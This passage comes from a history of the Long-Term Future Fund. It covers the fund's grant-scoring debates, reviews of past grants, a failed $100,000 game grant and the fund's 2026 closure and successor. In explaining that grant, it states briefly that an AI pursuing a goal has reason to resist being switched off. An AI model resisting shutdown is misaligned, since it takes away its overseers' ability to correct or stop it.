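By December 2020 the fund was using averages again. Vollmer thought this was close to ideal, because a few enthusiastic managers could still get a grant approved if their colleagues were neutral. Whether they could depended on the threshold, since the fund generally paid for everything above it. A threshold of 1.5 would allow both projects in the example to be funded, while 1.9 would allow only A. Vollmer suggested that the fund might lower its threshold a little.

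The managers could have tested the two approaches by looking back at grants they had scored very differently. One of them proposed this in the same session, but the fund then had no systematic programme for evaluating past grants.

### Had the fund become too cautious?

By then some readers had the opposite worry from Morgan's. One of them, apparently Linch Zhang, who later became a fund manager, had read the three payout reports of 2020, found no grant that looked obviously foolish, and disagreed with only one. The reader found this suspicious. The fund was supposed to find good projects that ordinary donors could not judge, so its choices should sometimes have puzzled an informed outsider.

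Open Philanthropy let its staff spend up to 10% of their grant money at their own discretion, even if its leaders were not convinced. Zhang wanted the LTFF to have a similar rule, or a slightly bolder one. Zhang also admitted misjudging the April 2019 round, because several grants that had looked among the most doubtful at the time now seemed good.

Adam Gleave defended legibility, or how easily a donor without inside knowledge can see why the managers made a grant. He argued that accountability usually makes organisations work better, and that donors cannot hold a fund to account if they do not understand its decisions. Donors also reasonably give less to a fund they cannot check, so a slightly less effective fund that raises more money may do more good. A fund that outsiders understand can also attract people who do not yet know or trust its managers.

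Gleave did not think this had changed his votes. He said he voted much as he would if the money were his own, apart from taking extra care over conflicts of interest. When a grant needed a lot of background to understand, the managers sometimes passed it to a private donor. One reader replied that the fund could earn trust by checking how its past grants had turned out, and would then have less need to make each new one look sensible.

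Habryka agreed with Zhang. He wrote that pressure towards safer grants had reduced the fund's expected value "by a lot", and that this was one reason he had become less involved. He especially regretted the departure of Alex Zhu, who had backed some of the most speculative research in the April 2019 round. He gave no examples of good projects that the fund had turned down because they were hard to explain, so the size of the loss is difficult to judge. Zhang had offered a more innocent partial explanation, that readers had grown used to grants for independent researchers.

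Gleave and Vollmer suggested splitting the fund in two so that donors could choose. One part would rely on the managers' judgement and make the speculative grants. The other would support established organisations whose value was easier to explain. Vollmer described the plan as tentative. One reader liked it because they found the existing fund hard to recommend to friends who agreed with effective altruism but had no special trust in the fund's grant-makers.

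The same reader noticed that the safer half would revive an old problem. Open Philanthropy already supported many of the organisations that half would fund, so donors' gifts might only free up Open Philanthropy's money. Vollmer proposed telling donors this, which would be honest but would not make their gifts more useful.

### Projects that others had turned down

Linch Zhang's later experience as a fund manager supplied the main argument for caution. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), Zhang warned new funders about adverse selection, where a well-known project may be short of money because better-informed funders have already examined it and said no.

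Suppose 100 projects need money and half of them are good. A careful first funder pays for 40 of the 50 good projects and mistakenly pays for 10 of the 50 bad ones. Only 10 of the 50 projects left are good. A second funder who picks from these at random, without knowing about the first, has a 20% chance of finding a good project, compared with 50% among the original 100.

The second funder often cannot find out, because the LTFF, as Zhang explained, rarely published its reasons for rejecting someone. They might include private information, take a long time to write up or put off other applicants. The post gives anonymised examples, with some details changed or combined. In one, an academic's application described a line of research as new, but a scientist in a neighbouring field told Zhang that it was common. In others, the managers found credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Several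 donors told a manager that they had funded a project quickly because they were sure the LTFF would fund it anyway. In some of these cases, the LTFF had already rejected the project.

Zhang also gave a counterexample. Minor warning signs in an applicant's history led Zhang to start investigating, but another funder had already paid the applicant, apparently without the same checks. As far as Zhang could later tell, none of the worries came true. Zhang also stressed that the managers rejected most applications because they thought the likely results did not justify the cost, not because of misconduct.

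How far this applies to the LTFF depends on whether other funders had already considered its applicants. Asya Bergal estimated that only about 10% of the higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy, which suggests that Open Philanthropy had not rejected most of them. The risk was greater when the LTFF funded a project that a sister fund had declined, as it did with Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow.

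Sharing information among funders would reduce the problem, and the LTFF had been doing this with one team at Open Philanthropy for about a year. But if funders also share their opinions of a project, they may all make the same mistake and lose the benefit of having several funders. In the comments, Linch Zhang proposed that funders should tell each other about serious character problems and about specialist advice that others would struggle to get, but not that an application had fallen below their bar. Another commenter objected to funders sharing criticism in private without the applicant being able to respond.

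Austin, a grant-maker at the newer funder Manifund, doubted that guarding against adverse selection was worth much effort. A start-up investor will back 99 failures rather than miss the one company that repays everything, and hits-based giving follows the same logic. Jeff Kaufman replied that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad grant in this field can do harm. It could, for instance, pay a combative person to speak for the cause or fund someone careless with dangerous information.

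Austin answered with two hypothetical sets of 100 projects. If one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 and the rest are worth nothing, funding all of them produces a net gain of 600. If two are worth +1,000, three are worth −1,000 and the rest are worth nothing, funding all of them produces a net loss of 1,000, so careful screening matters a great deal. Austin guessed that the first case was closer to the truth, but had no data on how often grants did harm.

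Apart from the worry about reputation, Habryka's critics in April 2019 mostly argued that the grants would waste money, not that they would cause harm. Habryka saw limited downside in the book grant and thought Flexman's was very unlikely to do serious damage. He was more concerned about AI Safety Camp, where he and another grant-maker thought that conflict or misconduct at a residential event could hurt participants and drive good people out of the field. The camp's $25,000 grant was not among the four that one reader listed as having drawn repeated objections.

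## What did the grants achieve, and why did the fund close?

Two years after the April 2019 argument, Sempere (2021) published the first attempt to check whether the disputed grants had worked, in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done this.

### The 2021 review

Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 from the fund in April 2019, suggested the project. Sempere covered the committee's first two rounds, November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere deliberately kept the method quick, briefly searching Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each grantee and sending some of them a follow-up message. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a perceived conflict of interest and sorted the other 23 as follows.

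| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30 to 40% and found it a little disappointing, but thought it might be about right for hits-based giving. The rate in the table is higher, since 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations. Those grants received 41% of the money. If the six unknown cases all turned out well, the share of successful grants would rise to 74%.

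Those six make a big difference because they accounted for more than a third of the money. Sempere at first assumed that grantees with no trace online had failed, but when he asked them, some had done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere told a reader that "expected" was relative to each grant, which he judged by whether it achieved the purpose in the managers' explanation or something about as valuable. A modest workshop that took place as planned could therefore score as well as research that changed the field. Another reader pointed out that the table would look the same if a single grant had produced 99% of the value. Hits-based giving depends on the size of the few largest successes, so the review can't show whether it worked. One reader took the results as a sign that the fund had been too cautious, because so few grants had clearly failed.

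Sempere shared the verdicts on individual grants with some of the fund's managers but did not publish them, partly to spare people who had taken a reasonable risk and partly because a mistaken verdict could hurt someone. Six months earlier, Jonas Vollmer had also declined to name publicly the April 2019 grants he thought had not been good, so donors knew that some grants had disappointed but not which ones.

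In the review, grantees who had already done similar work seem to have done significantly better. Sempere suggested that people often start something for free, show that they can do it and get paid later. But the fund was meant to help people with little track record, and those who have one are also more likely to find money elsewhere. Conferences and workshops also did well, since they generally took place. The April 2019 round had paid for two, including Tessa Alexanian's biosecurity summit.

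### Videos about AI and a meeting place in Moscow

Sempere published two verdicts in full. One was that Robert Miles's $39,000 video grant did better than expected. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view, but added that views matter only if they lead to something else, such as new researchers or donors.

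The fund renewed Miles's grant in November 2020. Adam Gleave explained in the fund's question session that December that its managers set a higher bar for renewals. They were willing to try projects that would probably fail, but not to keep paying for them. In 2024 another manager knew of people who traced their decision to work on AI safety to Miles's videos, which is much better evidence of impact than a view count.

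Kocherga, the community centre in Moscow, did about as well as expected. According to its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, the grant kept it open until it could support itself in 2020. It then moved online and ran 8 to 12 events a week, with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere thought the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier.

The LTFF's money may well have saved Kocherga, but it is unclear how much good the centre did. Miles's videos reached far more people, but he was already making them before the grant, and by 2021 viewers were giving him about $12,000 a year. Nobody knows how many of the nine videos he would have made without the grant.

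The same difficulty affects every success story about the fund. The managers chose people they expected to do well, so many of the recipients would have done well without the money. Alex Turner's grant, for example, may have funded some extra terms of research, but he was already well into his doctorate, so we can't credit the grant with his whole career.

Suppose, for example, that a fund gives $40,000 each to 20 people, and ten of them go on to do excellent work. That looks like one success for every $80,000. But if eight of the ten would have done equally well without a grant, the fund caused only two successes, at $400,000 each.

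The managers scored their applicants, so they could have compared people just above the threshold with people just below it. The comparison would have been rough, because some rejected applicants found money elsewhere and the groups would have been small. But donors would have learned more from it than from a list of grantees who did well.

### The $100,000 video game

The best-known failure came later, when more money was available. In July 2022 the fund approved $100,000 for Lone Pine Games to develop and market a game about the stop button problem, which is how to design an AI system that doesn't resist being switched off. A system pursuing a goal has a reason to resist, since it can't reach the goal once it is off.

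Almost two years later, *Review of Past Grants* (Nicolae, 2024) could find no sign of the game apart from the fund's own record of the grant. The company had released one earlier game, a city simulator, and had since abandoned it. Nicolae doubted that the new game would have been worth the money even if it had appeared, because Miles had already explained the problem in two videos in 2017. The same $100,000 could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives.

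The manager who had assessed the application, apparently Oliver Habryka, replied in the discussion of *Review of Past Grants* that the grant was "bad in-retrospect" and that he probably wouldn't make it again. He still thought games were a promising way to explain safety ideas. He also said most early-stage projects fail and $100,000 buys only two to five months of a good software engineer's time at market rates. When the fund made the grant, good projects were hard to find and the movement had a great deal of money, some of it from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November.

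Another manager, who like Habryka had no survey data, was sceptical of the whole genre. This manager knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of a well-made game about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, even though it had attracted more than 450,000 players in 11 days. Habryka knew several people who had learned safety ideas from the game and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000.

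A commenter separated two risks that the managers' replies had treated as one. A funder may reasonably gamble on whether a game will influence its players, which nobody can predict, but whether the game gets made at all should be much less of a gamble. The fund could have reduced this second risk by paying in stages, but did not. One of its managers said that agreeing on the stages could easily double the time needed to assess an application. Even so, a few more hours of vetting would have been little extra work for a grant of this size. The same manager believed that the developer had worked the promised hours, and was reluctant to demand money back when nobody had defined satisfactory progress in advance.

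Several people objected to the comparison with children's lives because the fund had promised donors that it would spend their money on the long-term future. That is a good defence of the managers, but it does not help a donor who is still choosing between causes. Habryka told readers not to give to the LTFF if they wanted the kind of rigour GiveWell applies to health charities.

One failed game is weak evidence about the other grants. Nicolae said there were many worse cases, including creators who had made barely any content and researchers who had published no papers, but did not list them. A fund manager asked for the list to compare it with the progress reports that grantees sent every six months. The manager said the fund had commissioned a review of past grants but was unhappy with the result. One commenter proposed spending 2% of the grant budget on an outside evaluator, which at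 $1 million a year would come to $60,000 for a review of three years' grants. That would have been well worth the money, because so much of the argument rested on anecdotes.

### Bergal's verdict

In 2023, when preparing to step down as chair, Asya Bergal thought the fund had probably done a lot of good. It was one of the first funders to make small grants to individuals, and for a time it was the only one that would consider almost any project at any time of year. Bergal had replaced three rounds a year with rolling applications, and believed this had brought in projects that other funders never saw.

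Bergal thought some of the grants had been great, including those for Miles's videos, the AI safety podcast AXRP, MATS (then called SERI MATS), and Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events. Austin Chen, formerly of Manifold, went on to found Manifund. Bergal did not claim that the LTFF caused all this, and these grants were the chair's favourites, not a random sample.

Bergal was more critical of how the fund treated its applicants. The fund received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023, but most of its managers still worked only 3 to 10 hours a week on it. The median reply time was 29 days in the later period, but the average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, so some people had waited a very long time. Bergal also thought the fund had turned from a lively place for argument into a "solitary grantmaking machine". Managers came and went, and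 by the later period usually only one of them looked closely at an application before the chair or another colleague checked it.

The growth also made the fund harder to check. Bergal stopped requiring detailed payout reports because the managers had too many applications to assess, and let grantees keep their grants out of the public record. According to Bergal and colleagues, 52 grantees did so in the sixteen months to April 2023, and their grants totaled $1.41 million, about 12% of what the fund paid out. Bergal thought that making more good grants was worth the loss of openness. This may be right for sensitive work, but the changes left outsiders with even less information than Sempere had.

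A former manager who had left the fund after FTX collapsed replied with a harsher view. They had decided not to return, partly because they doubted a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. They proposed hiring people who had more time, even if those people had less expertise.

### Why the managers closed the fund

The LTFF still had about $3.7 million when EA Funds announced in August 2026 the decision to close it, so a lack of money was not the reason. Caleb Parikh, the fund's last head, explained the reasons and stressed that other managers might not share all of them.

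One reason was that the LTFF was no longer so unusual. When it began, few others made grants in AI safety, but by 2026 several funders had large programmes for technical research, policy and career changes. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, gives rough figures for some of these funders' work in 2025. The averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Grants | Average grant |
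|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |

The largest funder still mostly made large grants, but newer and much smaller funders had moved into the gap that Habryka described. They included Manifund and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making fast grants to individuals and new projects in 2026. BlueDot expected to give about $4 million that year, slightly more than the bulletin's estimate for the LTFF.

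The managers also wanted to do other things. Habryka, for instance, was building a new funding platform. Parikh doubted that the field's main problem was a shortage of time to assess applications, even with billions of dollars expected from employees of AI companies. Parikh thought it mattered more to notice neglected ideas early and act on them, and that full-time grant-makers were badly placed to do this because they spent too little time doing research or running organisations. The LTFF's part-time system was meant to avoid this, but it depended on busy people continuing to give their time.

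The last reason was that CEA's limits had begun to conflict with the fund's purpose. CEA had launched the LTFF partly to back projects that might embarrass Open Philanthropy, and CEA's ability to pay individuals had once been one of the fund's main advantages. By 2026, Parikh found that many of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals, companies and projects close to policy, were also the ones that created the most legal work or put CEA's reputation at risk. Most of the fund's grants caused no such trouble, but Parikh had begun to decide what to consider partly by what CEA could comfortably handle, and no longer wanted to make that compromise.

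### Where the money went

The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and other longtermist projects, and gave about $0.9 million to a successor fund. They planned to distribute most of the $2.8 million through Lightcone Commons, the platform Habryka had just launched. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) listed about $2 million from the LTFF as part of the funding for the platform's first round.

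The platform uses the S-Process, which Habryka's team and others had developed for earlier funders. Each evaluator says which project should get the first dollar, how much it should get before another project becomes a better use of money, and so on down the list. Funders rank the evaluators in the same way, or choose projects themselves. When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total giving. For example, if a funder with $10 million would give a project up to $100,000 and another with $2 million would give it up to $150,000, they split the first $100,000 five to one. The smaller funder pays about $17,000 of that, then pays the last $50,000 alone.

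No funder or evaluator can veto another's choice, so one enthusiast with a budget is enough to get an odd project funded. This suits hits-based giving better than averaging a committee's scores does. The system's independence from the large funders is less clear. Of the roughly $24 million Habryka listed, $10 million came from Jaan Tallinn and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, one of the two main donors behind Coefficient Giving.

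The arrangement also meant that a fund Habryka helped run was sending money through a platform he controlled. Lightcone waived its usual fees on the LTFF's share (3% for the platform and 2% for evaluators), which would have been about $100,000 on $2 million. A commenter welcomed the waiver but said the bigger problem was that, in such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was acceptable only if everyone recognised it.

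Lightcone may have benefited in another way. Tallinn's $10 million depended on the platform raising $10 million from others, and the LTFF's money could count towards that. But the other funders on Habryka's list had already offered about $12 million, so the LTFF's share probably wasn't needed to reach that target.

By November 2026 the first round was over, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* invited readers to see what the round had funded. It is too early to judge those projects, since even Sempere's review gave grantees two years to produce results.

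### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds opened the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on the day it announced the closure. It gave the new fund a different name because Parikh thought that the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team should have to earn its own reputation.

The new fund does much of what the old one did. Anyone can apply at any time, and grants are typically under $150,000. EA Funds thinks a first $25,000 can still decide whether a pilot project happens, and that many large funders don't make grants that small. It also expects a large increase in donations from people made rich by AI, and wants to help start organisations that could use the money. This is a reason to doubt that other funders had made the LTFF's role unnecessary.

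The biggest change is who makes the decisions. Lowe Lundin, who previously ran an AI grant programme at Astralis Foundation, leads the fund full-time and is hiring a full-time colleague. Having full-time staff should help with the delays Bergal described, though it runs against Parikh's view that people who do the work themselves make better grant-makers. Parikh is nevertheless advising the new fund.

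It also has a narrower scope. For now it supports biosecurity work only where that overlaps with AI, so a general biosecurity summit like Alexanian's would not qualify. EA Funds asked people to judge the new fund by its quarterly reports and promised the first one before the end of 2026.
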